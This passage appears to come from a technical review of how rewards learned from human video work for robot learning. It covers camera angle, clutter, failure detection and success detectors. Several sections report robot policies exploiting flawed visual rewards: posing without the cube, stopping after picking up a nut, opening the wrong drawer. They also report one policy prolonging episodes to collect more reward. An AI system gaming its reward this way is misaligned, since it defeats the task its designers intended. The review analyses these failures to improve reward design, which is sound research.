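| Moving down, book to box | 100 → 84 | 100 → 100 |
| Pushing onto a book, box to cup | 91 → 18 | 93 → 70 |

The class score works fairly well with the new object in the first three tasks, as expected of a label that ignores objects. The fourth task is the only one with a second object, and success there drops sharply.

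Generic labels can't be the whole explanation, because the class score reached 91% on pushing a box onto a book with an equally generic label. A cup may be harder to slide onto a book without tipping it over, which would also explain why Adapt2Reward lost 23 points. The classifier may also have seen few clips of cups and books together. Adapt2Reward names the objects, but it also differs from the class score in its encoder, robot clips and use of failed attempts, so its 52-point lead on this task can't be attributed to the names alone. Retraining it with every object name replaced by "something" would show how much the names contribute.

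## What a change of body, camera or scene does to the reward

In the object swaps just described, the robot, camera and table stayed the same. A robot clip usually differs from the human training clips in all three, so a low success rate doesn't show which difference lowered the score. In the undated student study mentioned earlier, Canberk came closer to separating them by testing a classifier without training a robot. Canberk programmed a simulated robot to grasp and push objects, with enough random variation that some attempts failed. Canberk then recorded the attempts from five cameras and ran the clips through VideoMAE, an action classifier trained on Something-Something.

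The measure is the correlation between the class score and success. It would be 1 if all successful attempts got the same score and all failed attempts shared a lower one, and about 0 if the score were unrelated to success.

### The camera angle

The table gives the correlations in a simulator called iGibson. The first number in each cell is for the logit and the second for the probability.

| Camera | Grasping a banana | Pushing a banana left | Pushing a box left |
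|---|---|---|---|
| Low, from the side | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.54 |
| Right | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.05 | 0.64 / 0.31 |
| Left | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.03 / −0.18 | 0.35 / 0.06 |
| From the robot | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.33 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.23 |
| Above | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.51 / 0.49 |

The grasping score is an excellent predictor of success from the low camera but useless from the overhead camera, even though the attempts are the same. Canberk attributes this to the low camera's angle, which is almost perpendicular to the gripper's path and so captures the most movement. A banana rising towards an overhead camera hardly moves in the picture. A sideways push is visible from above, and the overhead score works fairly well for that task.

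Canberk doesn't report how many attempts each correlation is based on, so the smaller differences between cameras may be chance.

In simulation, Canberk recommends recording from every camera and using the highest score for each attempt. In iGibson, this did exactly as well as the low camera alone. In one test in a second simulator, it did worse than the best single camera, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.59. Taking the highest score over several stretches of the same video also lowered the grasping correlation, from 0.87 for 16 frames spread over the whole attempt to between 0.71 and 0.73. A maximum keeps the most inflated score, so a robot that learns from five cameras can earn a high reward for a bad attempt if the score from any one of them is too high.

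Yang and colleagues, who developed Adapt2Reward, trained policies on four Concept2Robot tasks with the camera moved to a new angle. When the robot learned from the class score, success fell by 5 or 6 points on three of the tasks and by 37 points, from 91% to 54%, on pushing a box onto a book. Each rate comes from 100 attempts, so any one of the small drops could be due to chance, though success fell on all three tasks. With Adapt2Reward, the largest drop was 12 points, also on the book task.

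Both rewards were trained on human clips filmed from many angles, so the variety of human video can't explain Adapt2Reward's advantage. Adapt2Reward was also trained on robot clips, including failures, and on randomly cropped and resized frames. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped it handle the change of camera.

The camera angle can also change within an attempt. *MARVL* (2026) switched cameras every five steps during one successful simulated run. The raw reward from a vision-language model jumped up and down with the view, while the reward from a version with a fine-tuned image encoder stayed steady.

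Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, give the reward model the camera's position as an extra input. They point out that a cube resting on another can look much like one standing behind it. The same ambiguity may explain why the box and the book suffered most from a new camera angle.

For each patch of the image, AnyviewMeter calculates a ray, the straight line through the room from the camera through that patch. Six numbers describe the ray. Three give its direction $d$, and three give its moment

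$$m = c \times d$$

where $c$ is the camera's position and $\times$ is the cross product. For a camera one metre above the origin that looks along the first axis, $c$ is (0, 0, 1), $d$ is (1, 0, 0) and $m$ is (0, 1, 0). If the camera moves two metres forward along the same line, $m$ stays the same, so the six numbers identify the line itself. A small network converts them into features and adds these to the features of the image patch.

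Tu and colleagues added the rays to Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots that estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. On a simulated cube-picking task filmed with a narrower field of view, the average error was 0.117 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.092 with the rays, a reduction of 21%. The reduction ranged from 14% to 27% across the four groups of cameras and was largest for familiar angles. The rays therefore seem to improve the estimates in general, without especially helping with unfamiliar cameras.

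Unlike the rays, a second camera can reveal what the arm hides from the first, but accuracy depends heavily on how the system combines the two views. Robometer's estimates from its best camera had a correlation of 0.788 with true progress, and averaging them with those from its worst camera cut this to 0.434. AnyviewMeter processes both images together, so it can use a detail in one to interpret the other. Over four simulated tasks, its error was 41% to 69% lower than the error from averaging two separate estimates. Most of this gain came from the joint processing; in a separate comparison on the cube-picking task, the rays reduced the error by only another 10% to 14%.

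Tu and colleagues used only robot video and scored recorded attempts without training a policy. They also had to calibrate every camera. This requirement would be an obstacle for a reward trained on Something-Something, because its crowd workers filmed at home and presumably didn't measure their cameras' positions. For a class-score reward, the practical remedy is still to record a few good and bad attempts from several angles and use the angle whose scores separate them best.

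### A robot arm in place of a hand

In all 15 iGibson comparisons, the logit follows success more closely than the probability does. Canberk suspects that a robot arm looks like a tool to the classifier. The arm raises the logits of labels such as "pushing something with something", which lowers the probability of the intended action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has only two labels. A clip of a hand pushing a cup gets a logit of 4 for "push" and 2 for "push with a tool". A clip of a robot making the same push also gets 4 for "push", but 5 for "push with a tool". The probabilities of "push" are

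$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2} = \frac{54.6}{62.0} = 0.88 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^4}{e^4+e^5} = \frac{54.6}{203.0} = 0.27$$

The probability drops by more than two thirds even though the logit for "push" hasn't changed.

A drop like this wouldn't change the ranking of attempts if the arm always raised the tool-use logit to 5, because the attempt with the highest logit for "push" would still have the highest probability. The ranking can change when the tool-use logit depends on the attempt. A gripper that misses the cup isn't using a tool on anything, so its clip might get a logit of 2 for both labels. Its probability of "push" would then be 0.50, compared with 0.27 for the successful push. A planner that compares probabilities would choose the miss, while one that compares logits would choose the push.

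The results from the second simulator, MuJoCo, don't support Canberk's conclusion that logits generally work better. Canberk repeated the grasping test in MuJoCo against three backgrounds. On light wood and on white, the probability had the higher correlation from the right, low and overhead cameras, and the logit did from the other two. On dark wood, the probability and logit columns are identical in every row, which looks like a copying error.

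Choosing the logit reduces one effect of the arm but leaves the arm in the picture. *Ag2Manip*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, removes it. In human kitchen videos from the Epic-Kitchens collection, one model marks the person in each frame and another fills the gap with a plausible continuation of the scene. The method also removes the robot from its own frames, so neither a hand nor a gripper should affect the score.

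They then trained an image encoder on the edited human videos. Each training example has three frames from one video, in order, and a fourth from another video. The encoder turns them into vectors $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ and $z'$, and the main part of its loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{S(z_1,z_2)}}{e^{S(z_1,z_2)} + e^{S(z_1,z_3)} + e^{S(z_1,z')}}$$

where $S$ is the negative of the distance between two vectors. The loss is small when the first frame is close to the second and far from the other two. After training, distances between frames should reflect how much of the task lies between them. The robot's reward depends on how much closer its current frame is to a picture of the finished task than the starting frame was.

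Li and colleagues tested Ag2Manip on 24 simulated tasks, with nine runs per task. It succeeded in 78.7% of runs. Two earlier methods, R3M and VIP, succeeded in 11.1% and 12.0% when trained on the same human videos with the people left in.

Much of that difference comes from how Ag2Manip learns movements rather than from appearance. During learning, it replaces the robot with a small free-floating sphere. It first learns where to move the sphere and then, once the sphere is near a place where a gripper could take hold, what force to apply. A separate program converts the result into arm movements. When Li and colleagues made the method learn with the robot's own movements instead, success fell to 43.5%. They attribute the remaining lead over R3M to the edited video.

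Li and colleagues tested the encoder more directly on 72 successful robot runs. They checked whether later frames were closer to the goal picture than earlier ones, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is perfect. Ag2Manip averaged 0.740, compared with 0.474 for R3M and 0.401 for VIP. CLIP reached 0.490 without special training on manipulation. Training on human video seems to have improved on CLIP's score only when the people were removed from the video.

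Painting out the agent leaves only its effect on the object, which is sometimes hard to see. Ag2Manip failed all nine runs at pressing a button, which Li and colleagues attribute to how little the picture changes. The filled-in area may also be wrong when a hand or gripper covers most of the object, because the model then has to generate the hidden part.

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) leave the arm in the picture but compute the reward only from points on the object. They collect clips of people doing each task from Epic-Kitchens and Ego4D, another large set of first-person videos. Tracking software follows a grid of points through each clip, and a second program marks which points lie on the object, such as a microwave. The person's camera also moves, so they subtract the average motion of the background.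 A network then learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame from the current images and the fraction of the clip that has passed.

When the robot makes an attempt, the software tracks the points on its microwave in the same way. The reward at each step compares the predicted and actual motion of every point $p$:

$$r_t = \sum_{p} \max\left(\frac{\Delta p^{\text{pred}}_t \cdot \Delta p^{\text{track}}_t}{\lVert \Delta p^{\text{pred}}_t \rVert\, \lVert \Delta p^{\text{track}}_t \rVert},\; 0\right)$$

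The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual motions. Suppose the network predicts that a point on the door will move 4 pixels left, but the point actually moves 3 pixels left and 4 down. The cosine is 12/(4 × 5) = 0.6. If the point moves right instead, it contributes 0. If the gripper misses the handle and the door stays still, the robot gets no reward, even if its gesture looks human.

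Only the direction counts, so a robot that opens the door slowly gets as much credit per step as a fast one. This removes one difference between human and robot movement. Verghese and Atkeson scaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1. Because completing the task ended the attempt, the robot learned to keep moving the object to collect more reward instead of finishing. They fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward, so that extra steps lowered the total.

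In a test of the reward on a real arm, a policy first learned to imitate ten robot demonstrations and then practised for 100 attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward during practice | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| VIP | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
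| Predicted motion | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP made the policy worse on all three tasks, while predicted motion improved it on all of them. However, three runs give only a rough average, and the standard deviation on the microwave task was 21 points. The comparison also favours predicted motion because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate network for each task, whereas VIP is a single general model. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that a reward learned from ordinary human video can improve a real robot. The predicted-motion method covers far fewer tasks than a 174-way classifier, and each new task needs its own human clips and a way to find the relevant object.

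### Background, clutter and rendering

Canberk's MuJoCo tests also show the effect of the background. These are the correlations between success at grasping and the logit:

| Camera | Dark wood | Light wood | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Low, from the side | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Above | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| From the robot | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Left | −0.11 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

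The background affects both the quality of the score and which camera works best. The right camera is best on dark wood and on white, and the low camera is slightly better on light wood. The left camera is among the worst in the tables, although Canberk's text calls it the best in this simulator. The right camera also does better on dark wood than on white, which doesn't support Canberk's suggestion that plain backgrounds work better.

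The low camera's correlation was 0.87 in iGibson and between 0.14 and 0.48 in MuJoCo. The difference may come from rendering, but the MuJoCo scene also had no table, and Canberk mentions shadows and the arm's position relative to the camera. A camera chosen carefully in one simulator may be a poor choice in another, and presumably in a real room as well.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments with the Concept2Robot tasks, adding distractor objects to the scene lowered success rates more than changing the camera angle did. The table gives success rates before and after they added the objects.

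| Task | Class score | Adapt2Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box from left to right | 91 → 37 | 86 → 66 |
| Pushing a box onto a book | 91 → 39 | 93 → 61 |
| Moving a box away from a box | 97 → 53 | 97 → 99 |
| Moving a box closer to a box | 90 → 71 | 87 → 91 |

When the class score was the reward, success fell by 19 to 54 points in cluttered scenes. Clutter may make the clip look less like the training clips, as a new background does. Another possible explanation is that the class score doesn't use object names, so a robot that pushes a distractor could score high while failing the test. Success fell far less with Adapt2Reward, which uses the names. Counting how often the robot moved a distractor instead of the box would distinguish between the two explanations.

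If the label is ambiguous, the reward has to depend on the object that matters, for example by tracking points on it. If the problem is appearance, the usual remedy is to vary the training images. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes edits that add or remove background objects, recolour them, alter a small part of the background, or put a hand, box or cloth in front of the scene. Each edited image keeps the progress value of the original, so the model learns to ignore these changes. The edits must not alter the target, the robot or the contact between them, because the original value would then be wrong.

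Some rewards already seem robust to such changes. DVD's performance barely dropped when only the colours changed. RARM tested its progress estimate on one successful real-robot attempt, separately adding glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the image and a tilt that imitated a misplaced camera. The estimate still rose almost steadily each time. But a reward that rose steadily for every clip would also pass this test. A stricter test would also check that the estimate for a failed attempt stays low under the same changes.

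Another approach is to separate information about the task from other information inside the model. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. First, a network learns to reconstruct the later part of a short clip from its beginning, the written instruction and a small set of extra numbers. The instruction already supplies the task, so the numbers should capture everything else, such as lighting. The researchers then freeze this network and train a second set of numbers to replace the instruction. These numbers should describe the task, and the reward uses only them. On 12 simulated tasks, robots trained with this reward and a success signal reached 94.3%, compared with 65.2% for ReWiND and 56.8% for the simulator's own reward. The videos came from robots, so it is unclear whether the method would also filter out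 a human hand.

XIPER deals with appearance by translating the robot's frames. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, assume that the expert's videos look different from the robot's, for instance because they come from a simulator. They train a translation network $T$ on frames of random movement from both sides. No frame on one side has an exact counterpart on the other, so the network learns to make its output as a whole look like the expert's frames while changing each frame as little as possible. A second network learns from the expert's videos to predict the next frame from up to 16 earlier ones. The reward is the log-probability that this network gives to the robot's translated frame:

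$$r_t = \ln p\big(T(o_t) \mid T(o_{t-k}), \dots, T(o_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's frame at time $t$ and $k$ is the number of earlier frames. The reward is high when the robot's movement, redrawn in the expert's style, continues as the expert's movement would.

The tests used simple simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah and a cart that balances a pole. In eight tasks the robot was grey and the expert orange, and in three the robot had a thicker body. XIPER beat the other methods on most of these tasks. VIPER, which uses the same kind of prediction without translation, worked reasonably well with the new colour, but its performance collapsed with the new body. XIPER's reward depended heavily on the translation, and on the pole-balancing task a slightly worse translator made learning fail.

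The team also translated video of a real arm into the style of a simulator. The translation removed the cables from the picture, and the reward rose and fell with the true reward in recorded attempts. No robot learned from this reward, and none of the tests used human video. Changing a gripper into a hand is a bigger change than recolouring a body from grey to orange, and the results with thicker bodies suggest that shape is harder to translate than colour. To use human video, XIPER would also need footage of people moving at random in the expert's setting, which ordinary collections of human video don't contain.

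### Adding human clips to a single robot clip

The remedies so far mostly remove a difference or make the reward ignore it. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, leave the human clips unedited and add one robot video, much as DVD mixes robot demonstrations with human clips, but without task labels. The network takes two frames from the same video and predicts how far apart they are in time. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the correct answer is

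$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

As the robot moves, its reward is the network's estimate of the distance from each frame to the next. The reward is positive when a step looks like progress and negative when it looks like the video running backwards. In a video of 101 frames, for example, the distance from frame 20 to frame 30 is 0.1, and the distance from frame 30 back to frame 20 is −0.1.

Liu and colleagues tested this with human video on three tasks from Meta-World. They built physical copies of the tasks and filmed people doing each one 20 times from a fixed camera and 20 times from varying angles. Robots had low success rates when they learned from only the human clips or only a single simulated robot video, but did much better when they learned from both.

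One robot video shows the arm, camera and rendering that the reward will be used with, but only one starting arrangement and one path. The human clips show more ways the task can unfold. Similarly, in DVD, a few robot clips made a large difference and adding more helped little.

The people in these clips were doing copies of the robot's tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that arbitrary internet video would help as much. The robots also received a signal from the simulator when they succeeded. When Liu and colleagues removed that signal in a separate test on all ten tasks, with 100 robot videos per task, no robot completed a task within the training time.

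Human video also helps less when robot video is plentiful. When Liu and colleagues added the 20 human clips to 100 robot videos instead of one, the robots learned slightly faster but reached about the same success rate.

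## Failed attempts that the reward scores as successes

An action classifier identifies which action a clip shows, but a reward has to reflect whether the attempt worked. If a robot pushes a drawer halfway shut and stops, "Closing something" is still a sensible label for the clip. If the classifier gives that label a high score, the robot is rewarded for a failed attempt. A failed attempt that scores as a success is called a false positive, and a model that judges whether an attempt achieved its task is called a success detector.

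Yang and colleagues designed Adapt2Reward to account for this difference. They point out that a video-language model can distinguish closing a drawer from opening one but may fail to detect that the drawer didn't close fully or that the robot accidentally reopened it.

### Failures in human video

Human video datasets contain few failed attempts. In Something-Something, people checked every clip against its description, so nearly every clip labelled "Closing something" should end with something closed. The classifier only has to separate these clips from clips with other labels. The direction a drawer moves is often enough for that, even if the drawer is left partly open.

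Some labels do distinguish pretended or failed actions from successful ones. *The “something something” video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* lists 22 labels that begin with "Pretending", including "Pretending to close [something] without actually closing it". A few others describe failed attempts, such as "Failing to put [something] into [something] because [something] does not fit" and "Pulling two ends of [something] but nothing happens". Goyal and colleagues added the pretended actions so that a network would have to base its classification on the object instead of the hand, as a reward must also do.

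Labels for pretending to do an action help most when the reward is a probability, because a clip that looks like pretending then gets a lower score for "Closing something". The logit for "Closing something" doesn't depend on the competing label.

But the labels miss many of the failures that matter to a robot. For example, no label covers pretending or failing to push something from left to right. And people in these clips fail because an object is too big or doesn't stick, or because they never meant to finish, whereas a robot fails because its gripper slips off the handle or stops too early.

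In *Win-Fail Action Recognition*, Parmar and Morris tested how well a network can tell success from failure in videos of people. They collected 817 pairs of clips, each with a successful and a failed attempt at the same kind of stunt, trick shot or party game. They left out celebrations and disappointed reactions, which would have revealed the outcome. A network that learned from one clip at a time judged 58.65% of clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

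Accuracy rose to 76.05% when the network learned from two clips at once and had to label both. A success then often appeared beside a failure at the same trick, which made the relevant difference easier to find. Parmar and Morris trained on only about 245 pairs, 30% of the total, so more data would probably help. A video network pretrained on Kinetics, the action recognition dataset, labelled both clips correctly 65.65% of the time, compared with 68.88% for a network pretrained on still photographs, although the video network also worked with smaller frames.

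### How a search for high scores selects errors

Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and a success detector accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and the detector accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 failures. Of the 140 accepted attempts, 45, or 32%, are real successes.

On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, 90% of the clips that the same detector accepts would be real successes. To reach 90% when the robot succeeds only 5% of the time, the detector would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of failures. The problem is therefore worst early in training, when successes are rarest and the robot most needs guidance.

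Learning makes this worse because the robot changes its attempts in response to the score. If many of the 95 accepted failures show the gripper resting against a half-closed drawer, the robot will learn to rest its gripper there. The detector will then accept more than 10% of failures, because more of them will be the kind it mistakes for successes. A planner that executes the highest-scoring of many candidates also favors failures that the detector wrongly scores highly.

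A false negative, a success that the reward misses, usually does less damage than a false positive. The robot loses one useful example but doesn't learn to repeat a mistake. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested this in a game, using artificial reward models with access to the game's internal state. False positives slowed learning considerably, and the results were worse than with no reward for following instructions, which is equivalent to missing every success.

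### Robots that exploited a visual reward

In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024) used VIP, a reward that estimates from the current image how close the robot is to a goal image. The robot had to pick up a cube, but VIP gave a high value to an image in which the arm was in the right final pose and the cube was still on the table. Biza and colleagues note that such states are easier to reach than the real goal, so robots tend to find them.

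In a test by Gumbsch and colleagues, a robot had to put a nut on a peg, and a vision-language model judged from video whether it had succeeded. The model often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The reward went up during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from MVR's, found in *CriticHack* that a rising success rate doesn't rule out this kind of exploitation. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They started with a policy that sometimes opened the wrong drawer and trained it further, using the success probability from Robometer, the general-purpose reward model, as the reward. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table. The figures are percentages of attempts.

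| Reward for further training | Simulator: right drawer | Simulator: wrong drawer | Real arm: right drawer | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Robometer with other drawers reset | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

With Robometer, success in the simulator rose by about 10 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often. On the real arm, opening the wrong drawer became the more common outcome.

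Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check. Among the initial policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the figure was only 54%. Most failures made no progress on the task and were easy to score low, which raised the overall figure.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. If $p_0(c)$ is the initial share of outcome $c$, its share after training is

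$$p_\beta(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\;\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\sum_{c'} p_0(c')\;\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c']}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, the expectation is over the initial policy's attempts with that outcome, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy change more.

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. For a rough calculation, I gave every attempt the average score for its outcome and set $\beta$ to 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. The exponentials are then 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43. Multiplying them by the initial shares of 17.2%, 14.1% and 68.7% and rescaling to total 100% gives 30% successes, 23% wrong-drawer attempts and 47% other failures.

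 The result is still close to the measured 27% and 25%.

Although successes score higher, wrong-drawer attempts still become more common during training because they only have to score above the average of the attempts they can replace. Researchers can test for this before training by labeling and scoring a few hundred of the initial policy's attempts, then comparing the average scores of the two groups. The test correctly predicted whether the unwanted outcome would become more common in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, although they made two of the predictions after training.

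They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, they returned the objects not named in the instruction to their starting positions, rendered the frames again and gave the new frames to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the problem almost disappeared (last row of the table).

Robometer is not a human action classifier, but a classifier's score would probably be at least as easy to exploit in this way, because the label "Opening something" fits both drawers equally well.

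### Adapt2Reward's failure prompts

Adapt2Reward adds failed robot clips to the training data. For the simulated drawer, faucet and cup tasks, Yang and colleagues used 280 successful and 280 failed robot clips per task, plus human clips from Something-Something. They started from Singularity, a video-language model, and trained it with three kinds of loss.

The first aligns people and robots. The model turns each clip into a vector $v$ of length one. For a given clip, $P$ is the set of human clips and successful robot clips in the training batch that have the same description:

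$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\log\frac{e^{v\cdot v_p/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

The sum over $j$ covers all human and successful robot clips in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Lowering this loss moves the embedding of a clip of a robot closing a drawer towards those of people closing drawers and away from those of other tasks.

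The method then sorts each task's failed clips into three clusters and repeats this after every pass through the training data. It uses spherical K-means, which groups vectors that point in similar directions. In the examples for closing a drawer, one cluster holds attempts in which the robot wanders over the table without touching the drawer. In another, the robot closes the drawer and reopens it, and in the third it lines up with the drawer but doesn't finish closing it.

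Each cluster gets a failure prompt, a short series of learned vectors that the model places before the task description. The prompt contains no actual words. Training adjusts its numbers until the combined text matches the clips in that cluster. If $t$ is the vector for the plain description and $t^f_k$ is the one for the description with failure prompt $k$, the loss for a successful clip is

$$L_{\text{success}} = -\log\frac{e^{v\cdot t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v\cdot t_j/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{v\cdot t^f_k/\tau}}$$

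where the $t_j$ are the descriptions in the batch. A successful clip has to match its own description better than it matches other tasks or failures at the same task. For a failed clip in cluster $k^*$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{failure}} = -\log\frac{e^{v\cdot t^f_{k^*}/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot t/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{v\cdot t^f_k/\tau}}$$

Suppose a failed clip's similarities, already divided by $\tau$, are 2 for the plain description, 3 for its own failure text, and 1 and 0 for the other two texts. The fraction is 20.1/31.2 = 0.64, and the loss is 0.44. Training would raise the 3 and lower the other values, including the 2 for the plain description.

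The paper prints the last two formulas without the minus sign and the logarithm. Minimising them in that form would push clips away from the texts they should match.

A simpler way to use failures is binary cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as DVD's. If $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $p$ is the predicted probability of success, the loss for one clip is

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\big[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

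The paper misprints the final term as $1-\log p$, which would make the loss for a failed clip fall without limit as $p$ approached zero.

Yang and colleagues expected plain cross-entropy to make the model overconfident, so that it would score successes like those in its training data high and anything unfamiliar low. In their comparison, adding failed clips substantially improved performance in new scenes and on new tasks, and failure prompts worked better than cross-entropy. On one unfamiliar task, the cross-entropy model gave high rewards to failed attempts, while Adapt2Reward separated them from successes.

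Some of the failures Yang and colleagues used came from random movement. Others were near-successes, which they made by adding noise to good attempts or took from partly trained policies. A mixture worked better than either kind alone, probably because the near-successes add cases such as an almost closed drawer, which random movement rarely produces, and the random failures add cases where the gripper is nowhere near the drawer.

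The number of clusters had little effect, but the length of the prompts seemed to matter. Average success on new tasks was 60.8% with one learned vector per prompt, 69.3% with two and 63.3% with four. It isn't clear why two did so much better than one or four, and some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

The failure prompts belong to particular training tasks, so a new task has none. The reward for a new task is the clip's similarity to the instruction, and any benefit has to come from what the model learned about failures on other tasks. Yang and colleagues also needed the simulator's true reward to sort successes from failures. On a real robot, a person would have to label the clips.

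### Describing failures in words

A person can also write the failure descriptions, which removes the need for failed clips. *Learning Manipulation Skills through Robot Chain-of-Thought with Sparse Failure Guidance* does this with VideoCLIP, the video-language model mentioned earlier. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, first divides the task into steps, such as approaching a door's handle, grasping it and pulling. If $z_v$ is the vector for a short stretch of the robot's video, the reward is

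$$r = \frac{\max_{l \in +} e^{z_v\cdot z_l/\tau}}{\max_{l \in +} e^{z_v\cdot z_l/\tau} + \sum_{l \in -} e^{z_v\cdot z_l/\tau}}$$

where "+" is the set of step descriptions and "−" is the set of failure descriptions. Suppose the best-matching step has a similarity of 2, already divided by $\tau$, and there is one failure description. If the failure's similarity is 1.5, the reward is 7.4/(7.4 + 4.5) = 0.62. If it is 3, the reward drops to 0.27, although the video matches the step just as well as before.

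On ten Meta-World tasks, the full method's average success rate was 5.4 times RoboCLIP's. Removing the failure descriptions lowered success, but they account for only part of the gain because the method also used GPT-4V to check the last image of each attempt. If GPT-4V classified the image as a success, the method added 100 to the reward and saved the attempt for the robot to imitate. The full method still did better on almost all tasks when the other rewards also used this check, bonus and imitation.

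Written descriptions cover only the failures that someone anticipated. They also depend on the model being able to distinguish, say, a closed door from a slightly open one.

### Learning from the robot's latest failures

Biza and colleagues' remedy for the missing cube is to keep updating the reward while the robot learns. Their method, Goal-Contrastive Rewards (GCR), saves the last frames of recent failed attempts and trains the reward to treat them as different from the goal:

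$$L = L_{\text{VIP}} - \omega_1 S(g, g') + \omega_2 S(g, g_{\text{neg}})$$

$S$ is the cosine similarity between two images. The first term is VIP's loss, which teaches the model how images progress over a successful video. The second raises the similarity between goal images $g$ and $g'$ from different successes, and the third lowers the similarity between a goal image and an image $g_{\text{neg}}$ from the end of a failed attempt. The weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ set the strength of the last two terms. If the robot learns to pose its arm without the cube, that pose soon appears among the failures and loses its high score.

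In simulation, robots with GCR learned to pick up a cube in two scenes and to move a can, in all four training runs for each task. They learned to stack blocks in one of four runs. VIP alone succeeded only on the easier cube task, even when it also trained on the robot's new attempts. New data evidently isn't enough unless the training labels which attempts failed.

Biza and colleagues added 100 videos of people opening a drawer to five of a real robot doing it, and the robot learned better with both. The term for matching goals seems important for this. When they removed it in a simulated test with videos from a second type of robot, those videos no longer helped.

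GCR requires failed attempts to be identified, so it can't replace a success detector. In simulation, the simulator provided the success signal. On the real robots, other vision models located the drawer or toy, and GPT-4's vision model answered a yes-or-no question about whether a kettle was open.

### Asking a model whether the task succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues framed success detection as answering a question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model, on clips that people had labelled with the moment of success. One test used a real robot arm that inserted gears into a basket or removed them.

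The table compares Flamingo with image classifiers built specially for each of the six gear tasks. Each figure is the balanced accuracy averaged over the tasks. Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test videos | Special classifiers | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera and scene as in training | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Camera on the other side | 65.7% | 83.8% |
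| Extra objects in the basket | 87.6% | 88.8% |

Flamingo was less accurate under familiar conditions but much more reliable with a new camera position. Still, the detector in the earlier example was also about 90% accurate, and two out of three attempts it accepted were failures. Du and colleagues call for more study of false positives and reward hacking before anyone trains policies with such a model.

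The results on ordinary human video were much weaker. Du and colleagues took clips from Ego4D, in which annotators had marked when an object changed state. They counted a clip as a success if it reached this moment and as a failure if it ended earlier. After fine-tuning, Flamingo answered 99% of the training questions correctly but only 62% of those about new videos. Without fine-tuning it scored 50%, the same as guessing.

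The examples counted as failures were the early parts of successful actions, so the test included no one who tried and failed. If a detector were right 62% of the time on both successes and failures, and a robot succeeded in 5% of its attempts, only about 8% of the attempts the detector accepted would be real successes.

Newer models still make such mistakes on robot video. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave a robot five out of five for placing a toy monkey on a towel, although the robot was still holding the toy in the air.

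Raising the threshold for success is an easy way to reduce false positives. In *VLAW* (2026), a fine-tuned vision-language model too often labeled failed attempts as successes when it simply answered yes or no. *VLAW* instead counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in a check of 40 attempts.

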